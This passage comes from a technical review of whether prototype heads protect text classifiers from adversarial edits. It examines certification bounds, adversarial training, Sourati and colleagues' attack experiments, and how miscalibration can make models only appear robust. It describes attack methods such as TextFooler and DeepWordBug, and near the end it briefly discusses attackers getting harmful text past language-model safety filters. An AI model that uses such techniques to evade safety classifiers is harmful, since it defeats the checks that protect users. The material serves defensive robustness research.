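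| PNPC on a pretrained network | Embeddings | CIFAR-10 | A fixed distance in the embedding | 80.3 | 40.5 |

A model with low certified accuracy can still resist attacks. The ordinary CBC model kept 68.1% accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, although its certificate covered almost no inputs. Training it to increase the bound raised certified accuracy to 15.2% but lowered accuracy under attack to 62.8%. Saralajew and colleagues attribute the loose certificate to repeated use of the triangle inequality. They write that they don't know why their shallow models withstand attacks so well.

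All the pixel results come from shallow models, which measure distance on the input itself. Changing an image by 1.58 moves it exactly 1.58 in the space where the prototypes lie, so the margin is a guarantee about the input. These models are less accurate on harder images, and a shallow GLVQ model classified only 48.6% of CIFAR-10 photographs correctly. Saralajew and colleagues note that, for a model with an encoder, their analysis applies only in the embedding space.

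Voráček and Hein show how much this restriction matters. For the last row of the table, they placed their prototypes in the embedding of AlexNet, a pretrained image network. The certificate covers 40.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images for movements up to a fixed distance in that embedding. But accuracy fell to 23% when an attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range, and to 0% at 8/255, or about 3%. The certificate still holds, so for the certified images, the small pixel changes must have moved the embedding beyond the certified distance.

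### Whether more prototypes provide redundancy

Redundancy protects a system when its parts fail separately. The distances to several prototypes don't fail separately, because they all depend on the same embedding, and a single edit that moves the embedding can change all of them.

With squared distances, extra prototypes may add nothing. Suppose we replace the prototype at $(0, 0)$ with two at $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, each with half the weight, and split the one at $(4, 0)$ into $(4, 1)$ and $(4, -1)$ in the same way. For every embedding, the average squared distance to each pair is exactly 1 more than the squared distance to the original prototype. The two additions cancel, so the boundary and the margin stay the same.

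Under the nearest-prototype rule, a new prototype of the correct class can widen a correctly classified text's margin but never narrow it. But the other classes usually get more prototypes as well, and these can narrow the margin. Adding a wrong-class prototype at $(3, 1)$ to the original example cuts the margin of the text at $(1, 1)$ from 1 to 0.32.

Voráček and Hein's results confirm that the position of the prototypes matters more than their number. A classifier that used all 60,000 MNIST training images as prototypes had a certified accuracy of 47.3% at size 1.58, compared with 73.0% for 4,000 trained prototypes. Yang and colleagues varied the number of prototypes from one to five per class on CIFAR-10 and found no gain in ordinary accuracy, which stayed between 90.4% and 90.7%. They did not measure accuracy under attack.

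The redundancy claim is more plausible for models such as ProtoLens, whose prototypes are compared with different spans of a text. The protection then comes from the separate span embeddings, which a classifier could combine without prototypes. The test in which Fanconi and colleagues removed prototypes doesn't settle whether the claim holds for ordinary prototype heads, because removing one prototype leaves the distances to the others unchanged, while an attack usually changes them.

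### How far an edit moves the embedding

The weakest premise is that a small edit moves the embedding only a little. This may well be true of a typical edit, but an attack keeps the edits that lower the correct class's score, and these move the embedding towards a boundary. In the AG News test by Jin and colleagues, replacing the words that TextFooler ranked highest reduced BERT's performance far more than replacing randomly chosen words. The argument therefore needs a limit on how far the worst edit can move the embedding. Abad Rocamora and colleagues similarly warn that attacks can shift CLIP's embeddings significantly.

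Khan and colleagues state the missing condition as a theorem. Suppose an encoder has a Lipschitz constant $L$, meaning that the embedding moves at most $L$ times as far as the input, and the predicted class stays the same for any embedding movement up to $\epsilon$. Then the predicted class also stays the same for any input change up to $\epsilon / L$.

For text, the size of an input change can be measured as the number of edits. If the head's prediction stays the same whenever the embedding moves by at most 1, and a single edit can move the embedding by at most $L = 0.4$, then two edits cannot change the prediction. Three edits could move the embedding by 1.2, so the guarantee does not cover them. Without a value for $L$, a certificate for the head does not guarantee robustness to even one edit.

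The losses in the main robustness study don't limit $L$, because they contain distances between prototypes and original training texts but no edited texts. Compact classes might still help indirectly, since an encoder that places many differently worded reviews close together is insensitive to some differences in wording. But it may still be sensitive to the changes an attacker would choose.

Even when the groups are compact, a one-word edit can move an embedding a long way. Changing a positive review into a negative one, one word at a time, takes its embedding from one group to the other. If both groups are tight and every intermediate text lies in one of them, some single word change must move the embedding across the entire gap. The text had a wide margin just before that change, yet one edit flipped its class. This is harmless if the edit replaces "good" with "bad", but it is a successful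 attack if the edit replaces "funny" with "laughable" and readers still consider the review positive.

Khan and colleagues tried to limit how far the embedding moves by changing the training. They added random noise to each training image and penalised the network whenever the embedding moved more than 0.032 times as far as the image had. On MNIST, the prototype head on this network kept 52.9% accuracy under the same strength of projected gradient descent attack that had reduced all the ordinary networks to nearly zero. The smallest successful Carlini–Wagner change also rose from 1.57 to 2.93.

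The method helped less on photographs. On CIFAR-10, the Carlini–Wagner figure for the prototype head stayed at 0.194. On Imagenette, it rose only from 0.387 to 0.414, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 76.4% to 67.2%.

The training did not establish a true bound either. Random noise added to the training images still broke the limit in 25% of cases on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, where the embedding moved on average 0.081 times as far as the image. An attacker can choose a direction that moves the embedding further than random noise does, so the real constant must be at least that large. Khan and colleagues therefore describe their robustness results as measurements, not guarantees.

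### Guarantees that count edits

Standard Lipschitz methods assume inputs of fixed length that can change by any small amount, but texts vary in length and change by whole characters or words. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, a 2026 review, therefore recommends measuring changes to text by Levenshtein distance, the fewest single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one text into another.

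Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) derived such a bound for a character-level network in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*. Their method, LipsLev, covers models that turn each character into a vector, combine neighbouring characters through several convolutional layers, sum the results over all positions, and score the classes with a linear layer.

To follow an edit through the network, they need a distance that works for sequences of vectors as well as for characters. They use the ERP distance (edit distance with real penalty). It aligns two sequences as cheaply as possible, where matching two vectors costs the length of their difference and skipping a vector costs its own length. They then calculate how much each layer can stretch this distance and multiply the results:

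$$G = \lVert w_A - w_B \rVert \cdot \prod_{i} M(K^{(i)}) \cdot M(E)$$

$M(E)$ is the largest change that one character edit can make to the sequence of character vectors. $M(K^{(i)})$ is the sum of the norms of the weight matrices in convolutional layer $i$. One edit can change the logit gap between classes A and B by at most $G$. If the gap is 5 and $G$ is 2, no two edits can change the prediction. During training, LipsLev divides each layer's output by that layer's Lipschitz constant, which keeps the Lipschitz constant of the whole network at or below one.

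On AG News, LipsLev verified 38.80% of the items against one character edit and 13.93% against two. It needs one pass through the network, while an earlier method needs one for every possible replacement, and there can be tens of thousands. The guarantee is modest, however, because AG News has four equally common classes, so a classifier that gave every item the same label would have a verified accuracy of 25% for any number of edits.

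LipsLev uses an ordinary linear head, but its bound could also apply to prototypes. Without the first factor, the product $G$ limits how far one edit can move the summed embedding. Dividing a nearest-prototype classifier's half-gap by this limit would give the number of edits guaranteed not to change its prediction. This follows from combining the published theorems and applies only to vector prototypes.

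ERP distance allows for shifted positions, but the distance between two grids does not, so a tensor prototype needs something else. In the earlier toy example, inserting a word with the value 0 changed the grid from 3, 0, 1, 0 to 0, 3, 0, 1. The squared distance between these grids is 20, but their ERP distance is 0.

Extending the bound to BERT is much harder. Hyunjik Kim, George Papamakarios and Andriy Mnih proved in 2021 that standard self-attention, the operation that mixes information between tokens, has no finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. BERT accepts only a finite number of different texts, so there is some limit on movement per edit, but the limit is useful only if it is small and someone can calculate it. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such methods, still describes LipsLev as a first step for language.

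Other guarantees for transformers are narrower. Some ensure that replacing words with synonyms from a fixed list can't change the prediction, but they don't cover insertions or deletions. *WARP* (2026), a method that corrects a transformer's mistakes by adjusting one inner layer, also provides a safe distance around each corrected example. That distance is measured in an inner representation of the text, so it has the same limitation as a certificate for a prototype head.

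Randomised smoothing does not require the encoder's Lipschitz constant. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses a version that deletes random tokens. The classifier labels many shortened copies of a text, and the most common label wins. If each copy loses a random 90% of its tokens, any given token survives in only 10% of the copies, so replacing it can change at most 10% of the votes. A class with 80% of the votes would keep at least 70%.

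Such a guarantee is probabilistic, because the votes are estimated from a sample, and it requires many passes through the model. The classifier must also work well on heavily shortened texts. It can have either kind of head, since the proof depends only on the votes.

### Training the encoder to resist edits

A developer can also train the encoder on edited texts without proving a bound. In their CLIP study, Abad Rocamora and colleagues minimise

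$$\sum_i \max_{x_i'} \lVert f_0(x_i) - f(x_i') \rVert^2$$

where $f_0$ is the original encoder, $f$ is the one in training and $x_i'$ is any allowed edit of the text $x_i$. This loss directly targets the premise that edits move the embedding only a little. It also prevents the encoder from lowering the loss by shrinking the whole space, because the target is the embedding from the original encoder, which stays fixed.

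Finding the worst edit for every text would take too long, so the LEAF method approximates it. It tries a space at each of 50 random positions and selects the position where this moves the embedding furthest from its target. It then tries 50 random characters there and trains on the worst one. For a small version of CLIP, attacking a batch of 128 sentences took about 3 seconds, compared with 118 seconds for a more thorough search. After one epoch of training, accuracy on attacked AG News items was almost the same for both methods, at 59.8% and 60.2%.

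Much of the benefit came from searching for harmful edits. On a larger CLIP model, training on random character changes raised accuracy under attack by 9.9 percentage points, while training on the worst of 50 changes raised it by 18.7 points, the improvement described earlier. The encoder trained on single-character edits was also more accurate than the original against attacks that changed up to five characters.

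The training can damage other abilities if it teaches the encoder to ignore edits that change meaning. A single letter can turn one real word into another, and an encoder that ignores the difference will confuse the two. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues allowed any character edit during training, CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, fell from 74.7% to 65.5%. Forbidding edits that created new English words avoided most of this loss.

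## The main experiment on prototype heads under text attacks

The margin argument can't show whether prototype heads protect text classifiers, because it depends on a useful limit on how far an edit can move the embedding, and BERT has none. Sourati and colleagues instead trained prototype and softmax heads on three encoders, attacked them and counted the failures. The final version of their study appeared in *Findings of EMNLP* in November 2024. At the best training settings, direct attacks succeeded less often against the prototype head in every comparison. Averaged over all settings, the prototype heads had a smaller advantage under direct attack and usually did worse than softmax heads on transferred perturbations.

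### The models and datasets

The encoders were ELECTRA-base, BART-base and BERT-Medium, a smaller version of BERT with 8 layers and 512-dimensional vectors. Sourati and colleagues chose BERT-Medium over BERT-base because some of the transferred perturbations came from BERT-base, and they wanted to test them on a different model. For BART, they started from a checkpoint that its developers had already fine-tuned on MNLI.

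The prototype models did not converge when all layers of the encoder were trained, so every layer except the last was frozen in both the prototype models and the ordinary classifiers. Freezing the same layers in both makes the comparison fairer, but developers who use an ordinary head often fine-tune the whole encoder, and the experiment doesn't show how a prototype head compares with a classifier trained that way.

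Both kinds of test used IMDB (two classes, 22,500 training texts), AG News (four classes, 112,400 training texts) and DBPedia (nine classes, 240,942 training texts). For a further test on transferred perturbations, the team used 148 sentences from Adversarial GLUE (AdvGLUE), a human-filtered benchmark. They trained the models for this test on SST-2, the matching set of ordinary film-review sentences.

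The parameter counts imply that each prototype is a grid with one row for each of 512 token positions, as in the ProtoTEx code. Four prototypes add 1,572,864 parameters to an encoder with 768-entry vectors, or 393,216 each, which equals 512 × 768. With 64 prototypes, the models grow by 18% to 23%. An ordinary linear layer that sorts one 768-entry vector into four classes has only 3,076 parameters. An earlier version of the paper credited the robustness to the architecture alone, "without any additional resources (data or parameters)", but the prototypes do add parameters.

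If the ordinary classifiers read only a single vector per text, they differ from the prototype models in the embedding as well as the head, as with ProtoTEx, and the results can't separate the two effects. A news item of 43 words fills only about a tenth of a grid with 512 rows, and padding fills the rest. Unless the code ignores the padding rows, they could account for most of the distance between a short text and a prototype.

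The other drawbacks are small. Training takes up to 5% longer with 16 prototypes, and classifying a text takes almost no extra time.

### 270 settings for each prototype head

The team varied the distance function (Euclidean or cosine), the number of prototypes (2, 4, 8, 16 or 64) and the weights of the clustering, interpretability and separation losses (0, 0.9 or 10 each). These options combine into 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 270 settings for each encoder and dataset.

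Sourati and colleagues report the prototype heads' results in two ways. The "best" figures come from the settings with the lowest attack success rate or the highest accuracy on edited texts, so they chose the settings using the same scores they report. The other figures are averages over all the settings. The ordinary classifiers have only one figure per test.

A developer who tuned the head on separate data would probably end up between the two, avoiding the worst settings but not always finding the best one. The average includes many settings that the study found harmful. A third of the 270 settings have the strictest clustering and a fifth have only two prototypes, so 47% have at least one of these problems.

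### Results under direct attack

In the direct tests, the team ran the five attacks against each trained model, aiming for 800 successful edits per attack. An attack that succeeds 80% of the time needs about 1,000 attempts to reach 800, which gives its success rate a 95% margin of error of about ±2.5 percentage points. A gap of one or two points between two models could therefore easily be chance, but a larger gap is unlikely to be.

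At its best settings, the prototype head had a lower attack success rate than the softmax head for every encoder, dataset and attack. For example, on AG News with BERT, TextFooler succeeded on 88.8% of correctly classified items with the softmax head and 70.5% with the prototype head. Averaged over settings, the rate for the prototype head was 82.1%.

The table compares the ordinary classifiers with the average over all prototype settings. The five-attack columns show the mean of the published success rates for the individual attacks.

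| Dataset | Encoder | Five attacks, softmax head (%) | Five attacks, prototype head (%) | TextFooler, softmax head (%) | TextFooler, prototype head (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BART | 46.0 | 42.4 | 76.5 | 76.2 |
| AG News | BERT | 59.9 | 51.4 | 88.8 | 82.1 |
| AG News | ELECTRA | 71.8 | 53.6 | 87.9 | 80.0 |
| DBPedia | BART | 36.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 49.4 |
| DBPedia | BERT | 30.7 | 27.1 | 61.3 | 51.3 |
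| DBPedia | ELECTRA | 44.1 | 26.3 | 75.3 | 46.5 |
| IMDB | BART | 85.3 | 65.8 | 100.0 | 88.5 |
| IMDB | BERT | 89.2 | 77.6 | 99.9 | 92.4 |
| IMDB | ELECTRA | 72.8 | 59.3 | 99.3 | 86.2 |

Averaged over all settings, the attack success rate against prototype heads is lower than the softmax figure in 44 of the 45 comparisons and equal in the other, BAE against BART on AG News. Across all 45, the mean success rate is 47.6% for prototypes and 59.6% for softmax. The advantage under direct attack therefore doesn't come only from picking the best of many settings, although that choice makes it look larger.

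The size of the advantage varies a lot across models and datasets. The mean reduction was 16.5 points for ELECTRA, 11.8 for BART and 7.9 for BERT. For BART on AG News, prototypes lowered TextFooler's success rate only from 76.5% to 76.2%, a difference well within the margin of error. On DBPedia, they lowered its success rate against ELECTRA from 75.3% to 46.5%.

The mean reduction in attack success also varied by attack, from 6.4 percentage points for BAE to 17.8 for DeepWordBug. The largest drop in the 45 comparisons was with ELECTRA on AG News, where DeepWordBug's success fell from 89.5% to 50.4%. These results show no sign that a comparison between grids is especially sensitive to the token shifts that DeepWordBug's misspellings cause, though it could have been.

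Although these heads are harder to fool, TextFooler still succeeded against the average prototype head on 86% to 92% of the IMDB reviews that head had classified correctly.

### How many words the attacks had to change

The average percentage of words perturbed depends far more on the settings. At the best settings, attacks had to change a larger share of words against the prototype head in 71% of the comparisons, but averaged over settings, the figure was only 31%.

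The clearest gains were on IMDB. TextFooler changed an average of 5.0% of the words to fool BERT with a softmax head and 15.4% to fool it with the best prototype head. Sourati and colleagues give an average review length of 234 tokens, so this is a rise from about 12 words to about 36 in a typical review. For BART, the share rose from 5.9% to 13.6%. Averaged over settings, the prototype head's figure for BERT was 7.1%, much closer to the softmax figure.

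In some comparisons, the share of words changed fell even at the best settings. TextBugger changed 58.0% of the words in DBPedia articles to fool ordinary ELECTRA, but 48.5% to fool the version with prototypes. A lower share doesn't necessarily mean a weaker defence, because the measure counts only successful attacks. If a head blocks the attacks that would have needed the most edits, only the easier ones remain and the average falls. Success rate and words changed therefore have to be read together, and at average settings one often suggests a stronger defence while the other suggests a weaker one.

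### Results on transferred perturbations

To build the transferred tests, the team attacked fine-tuned versions of BERT-base, RoBERTa and DistilBERT and collected 800 successful edits per model and attack. They kept a text only if the attack had fooled all three models, and used all three edited versions of it. On DBPedia, for example, BAE fooled all three models on 347 articles, which gives 1,041 edited texts. (The paper prints the product as 1,401 in one place but lists 1,041 in its dataset statistics.)

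The counts for IMDB don't fit this procedure. At most 800 reviews with three versions each would give no more than 2,400 texts per attack, but the paper lists 2,880 for TextFooler, 2,816 for PWWS and 2,408 for TextBugger. The team may have built the IMDB set differently, and it is unclear which head the mismatch would favour.

At the best settings, prototype heads were more accurate on the edited texts in 45 of 48 comparisons (93.7%). Two of the three exceptions were ELECTRA on DBPedia, where the prototype head was less accurate by 1.0 point on BAE's edits and 1.6 points on PWWS's. When results were averaged over settings, prototype heads were more accurate in only 31.2% of comparisons, counting one tie as a win.

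The next table gives mean accuracy over the five attacks for BERT and ELECTRA. The last column is for ordinary classifiers that the team also trained on adversarial examples.

| Dataset | Encoder | Softmax head (%) | Prototype head, best (%) | Prototype head, average (%) | Softmax head with adversarial examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | BERT | 67.6 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 73.0 |
| AG News | ELECTRA | 66.1 | 78.0 | 67.0 | 65.5 |
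| DBPedia | BERT | 71.9 | 76.3 | 71.0 | 82.4 |
| DBPedia | ELECTRA | 78.7 | 79.2 | 73.5 | 85.1 |
| IMDB | BERT | 81.3 | 82.7 | 77.1 | 86.5 |
| IMDB | ELECTRA | 92.9 | 93.4 | 81.4 | 93.8 |

Many of the 45 wins are small. The best prototype head gained about 12 points with ELECTRA on AG News, but only half a point with the same encoder on DBPedia and IMDB. The average prototype head did worse than the softmax head on all 15 IMDB tests across the three encoders, by 6.8 points on average.

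In the direct attacks, by contrast, the average prototype head did better on all 15 IMDB tests. A text that the model misclassifies before any edit doesn't count towards the attack success rate, but a model that makes many such mistakes will probably also do badly on transferred edits. Some of the 270 settings may produce less accurate classifiers, which could explain the contrast. Readers can't check this because Sourati and colleagues publish accuracies on original texts only for the best settings.

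Edits that don't target any classifier had little effect on either type of head. When GPT-3.5 paraphrased texts from the three datasets, accuracy fell by an average of 0.9 points with softmax heads and 0.5 points with prototype heads. The largest difference was for BART on AG News, where the softmax head lost 1.1 points and the prototype head gained 0.6.

The team also checked whether the attacks preserved meaning by comparing the original and edited texts with an OpenAI embedding model. The average similarity was 0.97, which suggests that most edits were small but can't show that a person would still choose the same label.

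### Training on adversarial examples

Developers can make a classifier more robust by keeping the softmax head and adding edited texts to the training data. Classifiers trained this way beat the best prototype heads in 71.2% of the transferred tests, or about 32 of 45. On DBPedia, training on edited texts raised BERT's mean accuracy by 10.5 points, compared with 4.4 for the best prototype head. BART's accuracy on edits from PWWS rose from 58.4% to 89.7%.

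Sourati and colleagues conclude that prototypes are preferable when efficiency matters, because they don't require extra data. That is an advantage, since collecting hundreds of successful attacks on several models takes time. But finding a good prototype head also takes work if its robustness depends on choosing among 270 settings.

The comparison favours adversarial training in one respect, because the team drew the extra training examples from the perturbations it had already compiled for the transferred tests. The classifier was therefore trained on edits from the same attacks and source models as the test edits. The team used this baseline only for transferred perturbations, so the results don't show whether it also beats prototypes under direct attack.

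Adversarial training didn't always help, even under these conditions. For ELECTRA on AG News, it lowered mean accuracy from 66.1% to 65.5%, while the best prototype head reached 78.0%. The two methods can be combined, since a prototype head can also be trained on edited texts. The study didn't test this combination, so its results don't show whether prototypes still help when the training data includes attacks.

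### AdvGLUE and the uneven SST-2 scores

On AdvGLUE, the average prototype head beat the ordinary head with all three encoders. It is the only transferred test where that happened.

| Encoder | Original SST-2, softmax head (%) | Original SST-2, prototype head (%) | AdvGLUE, softmax head (%) | AdvGLUE, prototype head, average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 93.1 | 90.0 | 29.8 | 37.6 |
| BERT | 83.9 | 77.8 | 42.0 | 47.1 |
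| ELECTRA | 87.6 | 98.5 | 44.3 | 56.4 |

At the best settings, accuracy on AdvGLUE rose further, to 51.1% for BERT and 65.6% for ELECTRA. The set has only 148 sentences, so the gain is about 13 more correct answers for BERT and about 32 for ELECTRA.

The sentences have two possible labels, so guessing would give about 50%. All three ordinary classifiers scored below that because the benchmark consists of sentences that similar models had misclassified. A classifier that merely made different mistakes, or more random ones, would therefore score closer to 50%. The results for BART and BERT are consistent with this, but ELECTRA's 65.6% is too far above 50% to be explained this way, so it is better evidence that the prototype head was robust to the edits.

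On unperturbed text from IMDB, AG News and DBPedia, every prototype head scored within 0.8 points of its softmax counterpart. On SST-2, the prototype head lost 3.1 points with BART and 6.1 with BERT, and gained 10.9 with ELECTRA. Sourati and colleagues write that their prototype heads did not sacrifice performance on unperturbed text, but the BART and BERT results on SST-2 contradict this.

A gain of that size from changing the head would be remarkable, and it does not fit the other eleven comparisons on original text. The 98.5% could be a misprint. If it is correct, something probably went wrong with the ordinary ELECTRA classifier on SST-2, and the same problem may explain part of its 21-point deficit on AdvGLUE. The largest gain on AdvGLUE is therefore measured against the least reliable baseline.

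### Comparison with GPT-4o and Llama 3

The team also asked GPT-4o and Llama 3 to classify the transferred perturbations. At least one ELECTRA-based prototype model was more accurate than both on each of the 16 tests, which covered every dataset and attack.

Prototypes explain little of the small models' advantage over the language models, since at least one ordinary classifier also beat both language models in 14 of the 16 tests. The exceptions were BAE's edits on AG News and the AdvGLUE sentences. The small models had trained on thousands of labelled examples from each dataset, while the language models received only a prompt with the class names. On unedited AG News items, GPT-4o matched the dataset's labels 71.4% of the time and Llama 3 68.2%, compared with more than 92% for all the trained classifiers.

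GPT-4o scored higher on edited AG News items than on the originals for four of the five attacks, with 79.9% on TextFooler's edits. The edited set probably contained clearer items, because each one came from a text that all three source models had classified correctly. The edits themselves are very unlikely to have made the news easier to classify. The comparison therefore reflects agreement with the dataset's labels more than resistance to edits.

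Poor formatting wasn't the cause. Only 0.5% of the language models' answers fell outside the list of classes, and asking for a numbered label instead of a name gave similar results.

### Which settings affect robustness

Sourati and colleagues tested each setting separately by fixing its value, choosing the best values for the other settings, and averaging the results over encoders and attacks. The attacks' success rates were clearly higher with the strictest clustering, and also with only two prototypes. The distance function and the weights of the interpretability and separation losses had no clear effect.

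Several of these results are unsurprising given the geometry of the heads. With normalised distances and no bias, squared Euclidean and cosine distance both give flat boundaries, so switching between them changes little. With only two prototypes, a head can hardly separate nine classes because so little information remains after centring or normalisation. With more than two, robustness stayed roughly stable up to 64 prototypes, which counts against the idea that more prototypes protect a classifier through redundancy.

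It is more surprising that the heads trained with a separation weight of 10 were about as robust as the others. With Euclidean distance, this weight allows the full objective to fall without limit as a prototype moves away from the data, at every interpretability weight tested. Training may have stopped before the prototypes moved far, or the linear layer may have learned to ignore the distant ones. The best models at that weight may also have used cosine distance, which prevents the problem.

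The clustering result matters most for the theory. If the margin argument is right, stronger clustering should make a classifier harder to fool, at least up to a point. Raising the clustering weight from 0.9 to 10 made the classifier easier to fool. A weight of 10 may be too strong, since this clustering loss ignores labels and can hold a misclassified text near a prototype of the wrong class. A moderate weight could still help, but the result rules out the simple version of the argument, in which tighter clustering is always better.

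### The printed spread figures

Sourati and colleagues explain the effect of clustering differently. They argue that a strong pull reduces the diversity of the embedding space, and support this with the mean and standard deviation of the "transformed" distances between texts and prototypes:

| Clustering weight | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $-0.24 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
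| 10 | $-0.18 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |

They interpret these figures as showing smaller distances under stronger clustering. But the exponents differ, and the printed standard deviation is almost nine times as large at a clustering weight of 10 as at 0.9, which contradicts their explanation. The two exponents could have been swapped by mistake, in which case the spread would shrink as they say.

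The near-zero averages suggest that the team centred the distances. If so, the mean can't show whether the distances became smaller.

The figures may reflect rounding error rather than spread. Neural networks usually store numbers in single precision, which has a relative rounding error of around $10^{-7}$. After full normalisation, each text's distances have a mean of zero apart from such errors. If the team averaged each text's distances and then took the mean and standard deviation of those averages, they would get tiny numbers much like the ones in the table. That would also explain why the reported standard deviations are so far below one, the value that full normalisation gives. This is a guess, because the published description doesn't include the calculation.

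Whatever the cause, the figures don't support the explanation. The finding that strict clustering made the heads easier to fool doesn't depend on the figures, because it is based on the attack results.

### A changed explanation between versions

Sourati and colleagues changed their explanation of why prototypes help between the 2023 preprint and the published version. In the preprint's abstract, they attributed the robustness mostly to the interpretability loss. In the published version, they found no sensitivity to that term, and in the abstract they instead cited the strictness of clustering and the number of prototypes.

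The experiments changed between the preprint and the later version. In the preprint, the team grouped the edits into character, word and sentence changes and tried only weights of 0 and 0.9 for the extra losses, so they could not have seen the harm from a clustering weight of 10. The later version reports results for five named attacks and a wider range of settings, so it is stronger evidence. Still, the first explanation did not hold in a broader test, which is a reason for caution about the second.

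In the published results, a head trained without the interpretability loss was about as robust as one trained with it. Interpretability may still be worth having, but these experiments don't show that it makes a classifier harder to fool.

In the published paper, Sourati and colleagues attribute the advantage to the design as a whole. They say that ordinary networks use hyperplanes that are prone to noise, whereas prototypes act as class centres. However, several common prototype heads also separate classes with hyperplanes, and the researchers measured neither the margins nor how far the attacks moved the embeddings. The attack results show a difference between the trained models but don't identify its cause.

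### Later work

Later papers on prototype networks address other parts of the problem. Sascha Saralajew, who co-wrote the study, went on to work on robustness guarantees. The radial basis function paper by Saralajew and colleagues (AAAI 2025) includes a loss that directly optimises robustness, but its attacks and certificates concern images. In *Language Model Meets Prototypes*, Wen (2025) works on text and aims to explain a classifier's decisions without losing the original language model's accuracy. Wen uses an attention network over graphs and extends the work to document classification.

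Prototype heads could also serve as safety filters, which block harmful requests to a language model or harmful answers from it. The 2024 results don't transfer directly to that use. Sourati and colleagues tested topics and sentiment, and counted every change from a right to a wrong label as a successful attack. Someone attacking a filter wants only one kind of error, a harmful text that passes as harmless. The average attack success rate over all classes could fall while that error stayed as easy to cause. A useful test would report the success rate for harmful texts separately, along with the share of harmless texts that the filter blocks by mistake.

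The study's code is public, so other researchers can repeat its tests. Rerunning them with settings chosen on separate validation data would show how much of the best results' advantage over the average a developer could expect to get.

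## Whether the measured gain is real robustness

A lower attack success rate means that an attack found fewer edits that fool the classifier, but it doesn't prove that fewer exist. In the direct attacks by Sourati and colleagues, the mean success rate over all encoders, datasets and attacks was 59.6% for softmax heads, 47.6% for prototype heads averaged over settings, and 37.8% for prototype heads at their best settings. Part of this difference could come from scores that mislead the attack, from picking the best of many settings, or from settings that classify poorly even without an attack. The published figures allow a partial check of each explanation.

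### Overconfident models that only look robust

All five attacks choose words by how far the correct class's probability falls. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that a miscalibrated model, one whose confidence doesn't match how often it is right, can easily spoil that signal. They fine-tuned DeBERTa, an encoder with an ordinary head, on short film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, then divided its logits by a very small temperature. This raised its average confidence from 97.08% to 99.98%. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes which one is largest, so the overconfident copy gives every text the same label as the original model, and the same edits fool both.

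The attacks nevertheless found far fewer of those edits. Accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to 65.6% under DeepWordBug.

Rounding, for example, can hide a word's effect from an attack. Suppose the correct class leads by a logit gap of 20, and deleting a certain word lowers the gap to 18. The exact probabilities are 0.999999998 and 0.999999985. In 32-bit arithmetic, which neural networks commonly use, the largest number below 1 is about 0.99999994, so both probabilities round to 1, and the attack can't distinguish this word from one that has no effect. At a temperature of 10, the gaps become 2 and 1.8 and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.86, so the attack can detect the word's effect.

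To measure the damage to the word rankings, Raina and colleagues compared the order in which an attack ranked each review's words for the original model and for the overconfident copy. The average rank correlation was 0.28 for PWWS and 0.29 for TextFooler, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

A very high temperature also hides information. On the film reviews, it brought average confidence down to 50.00007%, about 12 rounding steps above an even split, but raised accuracy under TextFooler only to 21.0%. On AG News, it raised accuracy under TextFooler from 31.6% to 59.2%, and overconfidence raised it to 84.8%. Overconfidence cut TextFooler's success rate on AG News from 66% to 10%. The largest reduction by any prototype head in the main study, for the same attack and dataset, was 18.3 points.

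An attacker who can see the logits can undo the effect. The attacker chooses the temperature at which the model's probabilities best fit a set of labelled validation texts, runs the attack on the rescaled scores, and then submits the edited texts to the original model. This brought accuracy back down from 54.4% to 17.8% under TextFooler and from 65.6% to 21.6% under DeepWordBug. Fitting the probabilities didn't work well for the underconfident copy, so the attacker instead searched for the temperature at which DeepWordBug was most effective. Using that temperature also brought accuracy under TextFooler back to 17.8%.

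Developers can create such a model by accident. Raina and colleagues tried DDi-AT, a form of adversarial training that rescales every gradient to the same length. The trained model was almost always close to 100% confident and kept 56.5% accuracy under TextFooler, which looked like a large improvement. After calibration, its accuracy under attack fell to 18.4%. Rescaling the gradients while training an ordinary model had nearly the same effect, so the apparent benefit came from this detail of the training code.

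### Whether prototype heads mislead the attack too

Sourati and colleagues don't report how confident their models were or describe any calibration before the attacks. They stopped training each model when its accuracy levelled off, which doesn't limit its confidence. Both teams used the TextAttack software library, so their attacks could in principle have failed for the same reason. The disturbance could also have affected the softmax heads, in which case the study would understate the advantage of prototypes.

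Distance normalisation could add another problem, though this hasn't been tested. It divides the logits by a number that varies with the text. In the earlier worked example, an edit moved the embedding halfway to the boundary while the probability stayed at 0.93. Calibration with one fixed temperature wouldn't help there, because the rescaled score would still be constant.

An attacker could instead skip the division and compute the logits from the centred distances. In the example, the gap between the classes then falls from 8.67 to 4.33, so the attacker can see that the edit made progress. Without a bias, skipping the division never changes the predicted class, so every successful edit found this way also works on the real model.

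In the main study, Sourati and colleagues found that heads with two prototypes were easier to fool, which counts against this explanation. A fully normalised head with two prototypes gives a constant score until the class flips, so it should appear unusually robust to a score-based attack. Their heads may not have used full normalisation, or the lack of a changing score to guide the attack may have mattered less than the crude boundaries.

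The tiny distances printed for different clustering weights suggest that the head may have been extremely underconfident, unless its linear layer had enormous weights or the figures are just rounding error. The attacks also succeeded more often at the strictest clustering, where the printed spread was larger, as they would if larger differences gave them a clearer signal. Rounding error is still more likely, because cross-entropy training normally pushes the logits apart. Anyone who retrains the models with the public code could settle this by printing their probabilities for a few hundred texts.

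The pattern across attacks provides some indirect evidence. Raina and colleagues also found that training the model at a temperature of 200 improved robustness even after calibration. The high temperature brings the probabilities closer together during training, which forces the model to push its logits further apart. The table compares their Rotten Tomatoes results, converted to falls in attack success rate, with those of the average prototype head in the main study.

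| Attack | Overconfident copy (points) | Underconfident copy (points) | High-temperature training, after calibration (points) | Average prototype head (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 7.1 | −0.2 | 4.3 | 6.4 |
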